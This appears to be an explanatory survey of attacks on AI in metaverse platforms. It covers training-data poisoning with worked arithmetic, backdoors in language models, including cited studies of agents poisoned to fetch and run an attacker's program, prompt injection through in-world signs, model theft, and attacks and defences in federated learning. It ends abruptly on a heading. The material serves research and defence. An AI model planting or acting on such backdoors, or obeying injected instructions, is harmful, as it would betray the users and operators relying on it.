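# Data Poisoning, Model Theft and Other Attacks on AI in Metaverse Platforms

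## Where AI is used in metaverse platforms and how it can be attacked

A metaverse platform is a shared virtual or augmented world that is persistent, meaning it keeps running and changing while any one user is away. Many users meet there, usually as avatars, digital figures that represent them. They enter through headsets, glasses, phones or ordinary computers. Platforms use AI to track hands and eyes, map rooms, filter chat, choose which places to show each user, generate objects on request and run some of the characters.

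These components are trained models, programs whose behaviour comes from example data rather than hand-written rules. An attacker can tamper with the examples or with the finished model's inputs. They can also steal the model, which is worth money and may retain information about the people whose data was used to train it. Researchers have studied such attacks for more than a decade, mostly on image and text classifiers unrelated to virtual worlds. There is much less research on immersive systems, and it is more recent.

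The word "metaverse" comes from Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel *Snow Crash* and still has no settled definition. *A Systematic Literature Review on Fundamental Technologies and Security Challenges* (Dey, Barradas and Hakak, 2025) defines it as a three-dimensional online environment where avatars interact in spaces decoupled from the physical world. *Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence-Extended Reality (AI-XR) for Metaverses* (Qayyum, Butt and colleagues, 2022) also includes augmented reality, which overlays virtual content on the user's real surroundings. The broader definition is more useful for studying attacks because augmented reality glasses rely on much the same camera, map and speech models as a virtual reality headset. The term "extended reality" (XR) covers virtual, augmented and mixed reality.

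### The platforms in 2026

Dey and colleagues count Roblox, Fortnite, VRChat, Rec Room and Meta's Horizon Worlds among the working prototypes of the metaverse. VRChat and Rec Room are social virtual reality platforms, while Roblox and Fortnite are primarily games, which most people play on a flat screen.

Roblox, where users build games for one another, averaged 138 million daily users between July and September 2026, according to Takahashi's *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%, but stock falls* (2026). That is down from 152 million a year earlier but up from 123 million in the previous quarter. Users spent nearly 34 billion hours on the platform from July to September, according to Qazinform's *Less playtime, more revenue* (2026).

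Meta spent the year moving Horizon Worlds away from virtual reality. In March the company announced that the app would leave its Quest headsets on 15 June and continue only on phones, which PC Gamer's *Another nail in the Metaverse coffin* (2026) covered as the end of the VR version. Within days Meta partly reversed the decision, and Vjestica (2026) added an update to *Meta is shutting down Horizon Worlds VR* that contradicted its headline. Worlds built on the newer Horizon Engine would still leave the headsets, as Luna (2026) explains in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR*. In September Meta confirmed that Worlds would largely move to Horizon Create, a phone app for building and playing games with AI tools. Sutrich (2026) tried the app in *I played with Meta's new AI gaming engine reboot* and found it very easy to use. Financial losses partly explain these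 changes. Mint's *Meta shuts down Horizon Worlds in VR* (2026) reports that Reality Labs, the division that makes the headsets, has lost around $80 billion since 2020.

Meta has announced a new headset, Meta VR Glasses, and is retiring old ones. According to *Meta Is Winding Down Quest 2 & Quest Pro Support Next Year* (Luna, 2026), Quest 2 and Quest Pro will get their last operating system release by March 2027 and security patches until the end of that year. New features will go only to Quest 3, Quest 3S and later devices. A weakness found in a Quest 2's tracking software in 2028 will probably not be fixed.

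The retreat changes which attacks matter most. A headset's cameras capture the user's hands and surroundings, and on some models the eyes, while a phone running Roblox or Horizon Create has a chat box, a microphone and a building tool. So the AI that most metaverse users deal with in 2026 runs on company servers, where it moderates, recommends and generates content.

### The AI components

| Component | Input | Where it usually runs | Who can influence its data |
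|---|---|---|---|
| Eye, hand and body tracking | Camera images, motion-sensor readings | Headset | The wearer; suppliers of training recordings; apps with sensor access |
| Room mapping | Camera and depth images, motion readings | Headset or phone, with shared maps on a server | Anyone who can change how the room looks; other users of a shared map |
| Speech recognition and translation | Microphone audio | Server or device | The speaker; any loudspeaker in earshot; suppliers of recordings |
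| Moderation | Text, voice, images, avatars, 3D scenes | Server | Everyone who posts; users who file reports; people who label examples |
| Age estimation | Images of a face | Server or phone | The person taking the check; suppliers of face images |
| Recommendation | Clicks, playing time, return visits, purchases | Server | All accounts, including automated ones |
| 3D generation | Text, speech, sketches, images | Server | Users who make requests; creators whose objects enter the training data |
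| Assistants and AI characters | Speech, text, camera images, the surrounding scene | Server, with some work on the device | The user; other people nearby; makers of signs and objects in view |

Companies publish little about where each model runs, so some of the placements given here are inferred from what the task requires. Hand tracking, for example, is unlikely to run on a distant server, because the round trip would make virtual fingers lag. In the general arrangement that Qayyum and colleagues describe, sensors on the device collect the data, the device or a nearby server processes it, and logs go to the cloud. They favour moving more models onto the device so that private data can stay there. But a model on the device is easier to copy, because the customer has the file.

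Tracking data is intimate. Qayyum and colleagues note that commercial headsets such as the HTC Vive Pro Eye already record eye movements, and that the VR pioneer Louis Rosenberg would ban collecting this data outside health care. Attackers can also target gaze models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted during training.

Roblox (2025) reported hundreds of models in production on its servers and more than 300 billion pieces of uploaded content in the last quarter of 2024, from text and voice chat to avatars. Its chief executive, David Baszucki, later said that it had over 400 models running more than 1.5 million inferences (single uses of a model) a second on the company's own machines and its cloud, according to remarks collected in *AI Index / Roblox Corporation* by the investor Swift Ventures. Brosofsky's *Roblox Heavily Invests In AI As Child Safety Lawsuits Gain Traction*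 mentions that some of these models do everyday jobs such as text-to-speech and translation.

Moderation is the heaviest AI workload. Roblox users send about 6 billion text messages and talk for 1.1 million hours a day, and the company tries to block violations before they reach other users, according to PYMNTS's *Roblox Uses AI to Filter Billions of User Interactions in Real Time*. To keep up, engineers shrink large models, either by training a small model to imitate the large one (distillation) or by storing its numbers less precisely (quantization). Roblox (2025) says its text filters can handle over 750,000 requests a second.

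Users can combine harmless objects into something harmful, such as a hateful symbol made of ordinary bricks. Matt Kaufman, Roblox's chief safety officer, told Fox News that the company already moderates every object in a virtual world but has long struggled with how objects combine. User reports and human moderators may still catch what the moderation models miss, and Roblox (2024) also has its moderators test the models for consistency. A coordinated group of attackers could file false reports, but whether this changes a model's behavior depends on how carefully the company checks reports before training on them.

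Roblox has also been adding facial age checks to decide who may chat with whom. A child may try to get past them by presenting an older sibling's face. Recommendation systems are vulnerable in a different way because they learn from user behaviour, which automated accounts can imitate. Qazinform reports that Roblox told shareholders it began tuning its recommendations for long-term retention in the second quarter of 2026. Weeks of regular play are more difficult to fake than clicks, so in theory the change may make the recommendations harder to manipulate.

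Roblox has its own 3D generation system, Cube, and Baszucki lists in-house models for 3D objects and for the behaviour of non-player characters. Sequoia Capital's *Roblox's Stef Corazza*, another investor's page, presents the platform's store of 3D objects, physics interactions and player behaviour as its advantage in building such models. According to a Longport summary of a 2025 earnings call, which is a weak source, the company captures over 30,000 years of human interaction a day for training. The amount, at least, is plausible, since 34 billion hours a quarter is roughly 42,000 years of play a day. If the claim is right, Roblox's players and creators are the people best placed to poison its models.

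Research prototypes give an idea of how metaverse platforms may use AI next. Ning, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) screened 637 papers for *When Generative Artificial Intelligence meets Extended Reality* and kept 26, leaving out purely theoretical work. One system in these papers turns hand-drawn sketches and spoken requests into 3D models inside the headset. Another answers anatomy students' questions aloud, and a third fills a learning game with AI characters. Design was the most common field, at 43% of the papers. Ning and colleagues name security and privacy among the areas that researchers have yet to explore.

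### One user's speech and movement through a virtual conference

Qayyum and colleagues combine several components in a case study of a conference. Participants attend from different places, each as a photorealistic avatar that mirrors their face, voice and gestures. Software translates what each speaker says into the listeners' languages and writes a transcript.

Suppose a participant speaks Arabic and points at a chart while she talks. A microphone records her voice, while depth cameras and laser scanners record her face and body. This live input is the first point an outsider can attack. A loudspeaker in her room can add sound to the recording, and a malicious app with access to the sensors can alter any of the input. Software then removes noise, blur and silences. This step stops some attacks, since it may remove a faint disturbance in the audio along with the background noise.

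Separate models then process her image and her voice. One set separates her body from the background, builds a three-dimensional mesh of it and moves the mesh as she moves. For her voice, an acoustic model turns sound into units of speech and a language model works out the likely words. After translation, a model called a neural vocoder produces the speech that a listener hears, in French for example. An error early in either process affects the steps that follow. If the speech recogniser gets her "not" wrong, the translation and the transcript will both contain the same error.

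All these models needed training on labeled recordings of the same kind. Whoever supplied the recordings or wrote the labels could have corrupted them. So could a company that rented out the computers used for training, and Qayyum and colleagues point out that developers often hand training to outside cloud services. The trained weights, the numbers that make up a model, are then stored on a server or on every participant's headset, and a thief needs only one copy. Another participant could also imitate the translator without stealing its weights, by speaking chosen sentences, saving each translation and slowly gathering enough pairs to train a similar model.

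Qayyum and colleagues conclude that the pipeline is open to attack at every stage. They analysed it only on paper and did not attack it, so their work shows where an attacker could try but not how often the attempt would work.

### Goals, knowledge and timing

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Dey and colleagues classify attackers' goals with an old scheme from computer security, which names three properties an attacker may try to violate. Integrity means that the system gives correct outputs, and a mistranslated speech violates it. Confidentiality means that secrets stay protected, including a model's weights and the personal data used to train it. Availability means that the service works when people need it, and freezing every avatar violates it.

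Attackers' knowledge of a model ranges from white-box to black-box. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate exactly how a change in the input affects the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Platforms sometimes provide white-box access themselves by publishing a model. Roblox has published a version of its voice safety classifier, a 94-million-parameter model that processes up to 400,000 hours of speech a day, so that other companies can use it. Anyone can study the published weights, but the version on Roblox's servers may differ, and the company has since added 22 languages to the classifier.

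The difference matters most for evasion attacks, which change the input to a finished model so that it gives a wrong output. Write F for the model, x for an honest input and Δx for the change. The attacker looks for the Δx that maximises

‖F(x) − F(x + Δx)‖

while keeping Δx too small for a person to notice. Without that limit the problem would be trivial, since one can always swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog. A white-box attacker computes the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest, and follows it. A black-box attacker estimates the gradient by adding random noise and recording the effect, which takes many queries.

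Text requires a different method because words are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts. In the method Qayyum and colleagues describe, the attacker scores each word for its influence on the output, tries replacements for the most influential words that preserve the meaning, and keeps the version that works best.

Attacks also differ in whether they corrupt a model's training or target the model once it is in use. Qayyum and colleagues report that training attacks in the literature typically affect about 1% of the examples. Backdoors are harder to detect than ordinary poisoning because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

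| Attack | What the attacker does | When | Main goal harmed | Access or knowledge needed | How it could look on a platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Alters part of the training data | Training | Integrity, sometimes availability | A way into the data | False reports teach a moderation model to pass insults |
| Backdoor | Plants hidden behaviour tied to a trigger | Training | Integrity | A way into the data or the training process | Any avatar with a certain pattern passes the filter |
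| Evasion | Changes an input to the trained model | Use | Integrity | White-box or black-box | A slightly altered texture hides a banned image |
| Prompt injection | Places text, images or sound where a language model will process them as instructions | Use | Integrity, confidentiality | Often only ordinary use of the platform | A sign in a virtual room redirects a visitor's assistant |
| Model file theft | Copies the stored weights | After training | Confidentiality | A way into a device, app or server | A rival copies a hand-tracking model out of an app |
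| Query extraction | Rebuilds the model, or a close imitation, from its answers | Use | Confidentiality | Black-box | A competitor imitates a translation service |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a given person's data went into the training | Use | Confidentiality | Often black-box | An employer tests whether a worker's recordings trained a health app |

The last column gives illustrative examples rather than actual incidents. Attackers can also combine attacks. For example, someone who steals a copy of a moderation model from a server has white-box access to it and can prepare evasion attacks offline, without sending the platform any suspicious queries.

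### Evidence from other fields

The surveys' main argument is that metaverse platforms are vulnerable because they will use technologies, such as face recognition, that researchers have already fooled. Dey and colleagues state that the metaverse could easily inherit the weaknesses of the technologies it uses. Qayyum and colleagues support the same argument with tables of accuracy before and after attack. Specially made glasses reduced a face recogniser's accuracy from 98.95% to 0%. Accuracy fell from 84% to 0% for a three-dimensional object detector, and from 95% to 19.5% for a classifier of toxic comments after the attackers used invisible characters and look-alike letters.

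None of these experiments took place on a metaverse platform. The faces came from collections of celebrity photographs, the object detector was meant for cars, and the comments were from Wikipedia. Qayyum and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the computer vision tasks as ones they expect the metaverse to use. The incident with the clearest victims in their survey, a $1.7 million theft from users of the OpenSea token marketplace, involved phishing and a flawed contract but no attack on an AI model. They cite one attack on actual VR users, in which Casey and colleagues steered people around a room "like joysticks" without their knowledge by manipulating the VR system's software, not a trained model.

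The results borrowed from other fields do show that the weakness is general. It appears in networks that process images, text, point clouds and radio signals, and the same kinds of network are probably vulnerable in a headset too, so a platform that has never tested its models has no good reason to assume they are safe.

The laboratory percentages themselves do not carry over to deployed models. An attack can become much less effective even when it is moved from one laboratory model to another. In one pair of results from Qayyum and colleagues' tables, an attack on object detectors cut performance from 72.07% to 3.36%, but when the attack was tested for transfer between detectors, performance fell only from 54.87% to 37.9%. Deployment adds further differences, since engineers may have distilled and quantized the model, a headset may check a camera against motion sensors, and human moderators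 may catch what a filter lets through. The 1% figure for poisoning is also hard to apply to a platform, because 1% of a laboratory dataset can be a few hundred pictures, compared with about three billion items for 1% of a quarter's uploads to Roblox, though the company presumably trains on a small selection.

How far a result transfers depends heavily on how the input reaches the model. Many of the image experiments assume that the attacker controls every pixel. This assumption fits hand tracking poorly, because lighting, distance and camera noise all disturb a prepared pattern. It is quite realistic for moderation of user-made content, since a creator uploads an avatar's texture as a digital file and can adjust it exactly, unless the platform compresses or rescales the image first. The invisible-character attack was tested under conditions even closer to those on a platform, because chat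 filters receive typed text, as the Wikipedia classifier did. A platform can easily weaken this attack by stripping such characters before the text reaches the model.

Defences have the same gap as attacks. Dey and colleagues found many countermeasures in the literature on metaverse security, but most were theoretical or untested in real-world environments.

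## Poisoning of training data

A person who can add or alter some of a model's training examples can change the model without having access to it. On a metaverse platform, many examples may come from users, and almost anyone can open an account. As with the other attacks, most of the evidence comes from outside virtual worlds.

### How poisoned examples change a model

Poisoning is an optimisation problem with two levels. The attacker first picks a set of poisoned examples, P. The victim then trains on P together with the clean data, D. Write θ for the model's weights, L for the error that training minimises and A for whatever the attacker wants to increase. The attacker looks for the P that maximises

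A(θ*(P)), where θ*(P) is the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P).

The inner problem takes a lot of computation because the attacker would have to train the whole model on each candidate P to find out exactly what it would do. Almost nobody can do this for a large model, so attackers use rules of thumb or test the poison on a smaller model of their own.

With a very simple model, anyone can do the calculation by hand. Suppose a chat filter scores each message for abusiveness and blocks everything above a threshold. It sets the threshold midway between the mean score of 1,000 benign messages, which is 2, and the mean score of 1,000 abusive ones, which is 8. The threshold is therefore 5. An attacker then gets 250 messages with a score of 10 into the training data under the label "benign". The benign mean becomes

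(1,000 × 2 + 250 × 10) / 1,250 = 3.6

and the threshold moves to (3.6 + 8) / 2 = 5.8. Insults that score between 5 and 5.8 now get through. The filter would still block the 250 messages themselves, whose only purpose was to move the mean.

If the filter had learned from 100,000 benign messages with the same mean, the 250 would have moved the threshold only to 5.01. For a model this simple, the damage depends on the attacker's share of the data, so a large platform's size gives it a lot of protection. Large language models can behave very differently.

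The attack on the filter is untargeted because it makes the filter worse at judging borderline messages in general. A targeted attack changes the output only for particular inputs, such as one hateful symbol or one person's name. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so ordinary tests tend to miss the attack. Backdoors are one kind of targeted attack.

The 250 messages also carried wrong labels, which a moderator reading them would notice. Attackers can avoid this by altering the examples and leaving the labels correct. For instance, an attacker could adjust the pixels in a picture of a chair until the model's internal representation of it is close to that of a banned symbol. The picture still looks like a chair and is still labeled "chair". Training on it teaches the model to classify images with similar representations as chairs, so the model may then classify the symbol as a chair.

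Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how untargeted damage grows with the amount of poison. They trained language models with a controlled share ε of corrupted text and compared each with a clean model of the same design. Their measure was perplexity, which is high when a model predicts text badly. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed

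Δ ≈ C ε^a

where a was not a whole number. This is odd, because they also prove that a should normally be 2. In a smooth training problem, poison shifts the weights in proportion to ε, and near the bottom of a valley in the error a small shift costs only its square.

Halder and colleagues attribute the difference to rare examples that carry a lot of information. Suppose training cuts off extreme values above some level τ. Raising τ keeps more of the rare clean information, so the error from cutting shrinks as τ^−β, but the error from poison grows as ετ^γ, where ε is the amount of poison. The total error is smallest when τ is near ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and squaring that error gives damage proportional to ε^a, with a = 2β/(β+γ). If β and γ are both 1, then a is 1 and halving the poison halves the damage, whereas with a = 2 it would cut the damage to a quarter. In this theory, small amounts of poison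 do more harm than the smooth theory predicts. Halder and colleagues checked it in simulations of a simple regression model, but its link to real language models remains a hypothesis.

### Routes into a platform's training data

User reports are the obvious way to poison a moderation model's training data. If the company turns reports into labels, a group could train the model to block a rival community's slang by filing false reports against that community. Training the model to allow insults is harder because the attackers need examples of insults labelled benign. They could appeal against correct removals, or flood reviewers with false reports until the reviewers start dismissing valid ones. Roblox's published accounts of its moderators' work do not establish that user reports become training labels.

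Recommendation systems learn from users' clicks and visits. Roblox, for example, tunes its recommendations for long-term retention, which almost certainly needs data on which users return. An attacker could have fake accounts play a popular game and then the attacker's own game. A system trained on such sequences would learn to recommend the attacker's game to people who play the popular one.

Researchers have attacked recommenders outside immersive platforms. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes UA-FedRec, an attack on news recommenders that train across many users' devices. It manipulates the numerical descriptions of news stories and users, and the number of examples a device reports. A news story is a reasonable stand-in for a virtual place, since recommenders for either learn from what people open. But a virtual world also records how long people stay and whom they meet,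 which may make fake behaviour easier to spot.

User-made objects could poison 3D generators. Public statements about Roblox's in-house 3D models indicate that the company likely trains them on creators' uploads, but do not specify which uploads. An attacker could publish hundreds of correctly titled swords with a small extremist emblem on the hilt, and a generator trained on them might learn to add the emblem to swords. This attack is hypothetical, and the closest measured evidence concerns image collections.

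Scraped or bought data is the fourth route. Some public datasets are only lists of web links, and an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace the pictures there. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), someone could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for roughly $60. A platform inherits the poison if it trains an image or texture generator on a poisoned collection or buys a generator trained on one.

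Comments on ordinary websites can also end up in training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would survive until training. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They did not post anything on live sites. Instead they replaced real comments in the stored pages with question-and-answer pairs and ran the pages through the tools that model developers use. The tools kept 71.9% of the planted comments when they extracted the text. Filters for format, language and quality then let through 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% in turn, or 5.5% overall. The chance of reaching the training data was therefore

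0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final data must try to poison about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. Advertisements placed through automated markets never reached the extracted text, because their content is not part of the page that the crawler saves.

Speech and chat inside a virtual world are mostly absent from the open web, so these figures are weak evidence about a platform's own logs. They are more relevant to language models that a platform gets from elsewhere. A company that builds AI characters on a general model inherits the effects of any data that strangers have planted in that model's training set.

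### The number of poisoned documents needed

Until recently, most experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would need more poisoned data to compromise them, and the largest models seemed the safest. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

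Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, and also trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and produce gibberish afterwards.

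The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is already enough to make text noticeably broken. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model, which had 600 million parameters, and 0.00016% for the largest, which had 13 billion. The largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no visible difference.

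Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to teach it a second behaviour, switching from English to German. They found it again in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task, when they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

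Diluting the poison kept the chat filter's threshold almost unchanged, but it did not protect the language models in the same way. The filter has only one threshold, and every message affects it. A large network can store a rare association separately, and training on clean text that never contains the trigger does little to remove that association. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

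In its summary, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Models also learn to produce gibberish easily. The experiment stopped before the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in the German experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both limits in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Using only clean data, they then trained each model further to be an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The poisoned behaviour was dangerous this time, since the agent would download and run a program from the attacker's server.

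Poison made up 0.1% of the text, far more than in the 2025 study. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a certain company's name, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%. The 92.7% rate came from documents that stated the rule in plain prose, for example as a note about a software fix, while sample conversations that demonstrated the rule led to a rate of 3.2%.

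Hu and colleagues then tested the rare string with fewer poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the final agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents held about 500,000 of the 100 billion tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish. The much weaker result therefore probably comes from the harder behaviour and the clean training that followed. The 1.4% figure also comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%. The count of 250 holds for one easy behaviour and should not be treated as a general threshold.

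It is also unclear whether bigger models are more vulnerable after clean training. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, attack success rose steeply with model size. Graf and colleagues found the opposite with planted comments that favoured one company over its competitor. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. *PoisonForge* (2026) found no consistent relationship with size across twelve models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. These experiments differed in the behaviour they taught, the later training and how they measured success. A fixed command may survive further training better than a mild preference.

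Fine-tuning is probably the bigger risk for metaverse platforms, because few train a large language model from scratch, but many could adapt one to their own slang, rules or characters with a modest number of examples. *PoisonForge* used ten poisoned examples in a set of about 1,000 to make models mention a chosen name in certain tasks. The attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average, and the best version of the attack exceeded 70% for eleven of the twelve models. The name appeared in other tasks only 0.47% of the time, and scores on standard tests changed by at most one percentage point. If a platform collected 1,000 dialogues from players to train a virtual shopkeeper, one player could easily write ten of them.

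Adding clean examples may even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the poisoned behaviour was again to answer in German after a trigger. A model trained only on poisoned examples did so at most 2.0% of the time, and diluting them with clean number sequences produced higher rates. This may be partly because training was close to unstable when most of the data was poisoned. When general instructions replaced the number sequences, the rate was 0%. The result is too narrow to show that dilution is dangerous in itself, but it is another reason not to rely on it as a defence.

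### Filtering and tracing the data

The simplest defence is to remove suspicious examples before training. In the chat filter, the company could discard any message labelled benign that scores closer to the abusive mean than to the benign one. This would remove all 250 messages with a score of 10. An attacker who expects this can instead submit messages with a score of 4.9, which pass the check and move the benign mean to 2.58 and the threshold to 5.29. Screening reduces the shift in the threshold from 0.8 to 0.29 but does not prevent the attack.

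A filter also has to catch nearly all the poisoned documents when a small number is enough. If an attacker inserts 2,500 of the gibberish documents and the filter removes 90%, the remaining 250 could still plant the backdoor. Gibberish is easy to notice, but the plain prose that worked best for Hu and colleagues has no odd format to search for, and a file path is an ordinary string.

Ordinary data-cleaning tools were not designed to detect poisoned text. Graf and colleagues found that 7.2% of pages with natural comments survived filtering, compared with 5.5% of pages with planted comments, a difference they do not consider significant. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the same study, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the planted false claims. Rewriting preserves a text's meaning, so it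 is less effective against propaganda, which does harm through the claims it makes.

Provenance records, which show where each example came from, let a company limit how many examples any one account contributes, give less weight to new accounts and remove a supplier's data if it discovers fraud. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources over anonymous web text. A metaverse platform can trace data more easily than a web crawler can, because every chat message, visit and uploaded object belongs to an account with a history. Attackers can weaken a per-account limit by using automated accounts, so the limit works best if it also considers account age, purchases or verified identity. Deleting poisoned data from the dataset does not remove its effect on a model that has already trained on it, so the company has to retrain the model, or at least train it further on clean data and check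 the result.

Checking a model for poisoning is difficult without knowing the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for clean ones. Since nobody can guarantee clean data, they consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it carries them out. This works for an assistant whose dangerous actions are easy to name, but it helps much less with a moderation model, which fails by letting harmful content through.

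### Federated learning

Filtering and provenance both require the company to see the data. Eye recordings and pictures of people's homes are so private that it may prefer not to. In federated learning, each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the server only an update, the change in the weights. If n devices send the updates Δ₁ to Δₙ, the server computes the next version of the model as

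w_new = w_old + (1/n)(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ).

Some systems give more weight to devices with more training examples. A device can then gain influence by exaggerating how many it has, which is why the attack on news recommenders falsifies that number.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, name three organisations that use federated learning: Google for predicting words on its Gboard keyboard, Apple for personalising Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for rating small firms' credit. None of these is an immersive platform, and no such platform appears to have announced that it trains this way. Roblox has little need for federated learning in text moderation, since the messages already pass through its servers. Headsets that track eyes and map rooms are better suited to it.

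An attacker who controls a device can poison its data or send a false update directly. If nine honest devices each send an update of +1 for a single weight and the attacker sends −19, the average is (9 − 19)/10 = −1, so one device in ten has reversed the direction of training on that weight for everyone. The median of the ten updates is still +1.

Taking the median of each weight is one form of robust aggregation, which combines updates so that a few bad ones do little harm. Another is the trimmed mean, which sorts the values for each weight, drops a fixed share at both ends and averages the rest. Dropping one value at each end removes the −19 and one of the +1s, so the result is +1.

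Krum, a distance-based rule, treats each update as a whole. It adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of devices and f is the maximum number of attackers the server expects. It then adopts the update with the lowest total. With ten devices and one attacker, each total covers seven neighbours. If the honest updates are identical and the attacker's is at a distance of 20 from them, each honest update scores 0 and the attacker's scores 7 × 20² = 2,800. Krum therefore adopts an honest update but discards the other eight.

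FLTrust uses trusted reference data. The server keeps a small clean dataset and computes its own update from it, g₀. Each device's update gᵢ gets a trust score

Sᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)),

where the cosine is 1 for two updates that point the same way and negative for updates that point in opposing directions. The server rescales every update to the length of g₀ and averages them by trust score. In the example the attacker's update points the wrong way, so its score is 0 and it has no effect.

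These rules look perfect in this example only because the nine honest devices send identical updates. Real users have different hands, rooms and habits, so their updates differ. Suppose the nine honest updates are instead spread evenly from 0.2 to 1.8, with a median of 1.0. One attacker who sends 0.2, a value that an honest device also sent, lowers the median to 0.9, and four attackers who do the same lower it to 0.6.

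Many attacks exploit the variation among honest updates. One, called "A Little Is Enough", keeps its update within a limited number of standard deviations of the honest average. Min-Max pushes its update as far as it can without its distance from any honest update exceeding the largest distance between two honest updates. The Fang attack can target Krum directly by searching for a harmful update that Krum will select. Such attacks often assume that the attacker can see the honest updates, but a real attacker might only be able to estimate them from a few devices of their own.

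Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences in 2,040 combinations of settings. They used two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures). Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on the digits and 71.2% on the pictures. The table gives averages over the attacks and settings for some of the methods.

| Method | Accuracy under false updates, digits | Accuracy under false updates, pictures | Success of attacks through poisoned data, digits |
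|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% |

FLAME groups updates by direction, limits their size and adds a little random noise. FLTrust did best in all three columns, but its advantage depends on clean reference data that resembles the users' data, which the benchmark supplied. A headset maker could record its own testers, but if they don't resemble its customers, FLTrust might give too little weight to updates from honest users with unusual hands or eyes.

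In the tests on digits, the trimmed mean and Krum did slightly worse against false updates than no defence. Much of the problem came from differences between users. In one setting, the median's accuracy was 91.9% when every device had a similar mix of digits but 52.3% when the mixes differed, while FLTrust's fell from 95.4% to 88.3%. Users of a metaverse platform differ at least as much, so the lower figures are probably the better guide.

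Attacks designed to look like honest updates often did less damage. "A Little Is Enough" left accuracy on the pictures at 70.1%, hardly below normal, while sending random noise instead of an update lowered it to 50.3%. However, the benchmark is a simulation with small models, and every device takes part in every round. A real system might choose a few hundred headsets at a time from millions, so an attacker would need to control many headsets to be present in most rounds.

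Attackers may also send honest updates for a while to earn trust and poison only some rounds, so a rule that assumes a fixed share of attackers removes too many updates in one round and too few in the next. Zhang, Yang and colleagues address this with a method that needs at least two devices known to be honest. The server reduces each update to the two dimensions in which the updates vary most, groups nearby points and uses the known devices to identify the honest group. It then tries to recover honest updates left outside that group. They report better results than earlier defences on two image datasets and one news recommendation dataset. A headset maker could use devices in its own laboratory as the known honest ones.

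All of these defences inspect individual updates, which conflicts with privacy. An update can reveal a lot about the data behind it, sometimes enough for a server to reconstruct training examples. Many systems therefore encrypt or mask each update so that the server can compute only the total. But if the ten updates in the example total −10, the server cannot then determine whether one device sent −19 or all ten sent −1.

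Some schemes try to get around this by computing the similarity between updates while they remain encrypted. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) identifies a serious flaw in one of them, ShieldFL. It hides the updates by adding random noise before comparing them, but it adds the same noise to every update. The differences between updates stay visible, so a participant who knows one update can work out the others.

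Wu and colleagues propose a repaired version in which two servers share the work and neither can read an update alone. It protects privacy only if the servers do not cooperate, so a headset maker would have to let an independent organisation run the second one. If one server tampers with the calculation, the updates stay private but the resulting model may be wrong.

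## Backdoors in eye-tracking and other perception models

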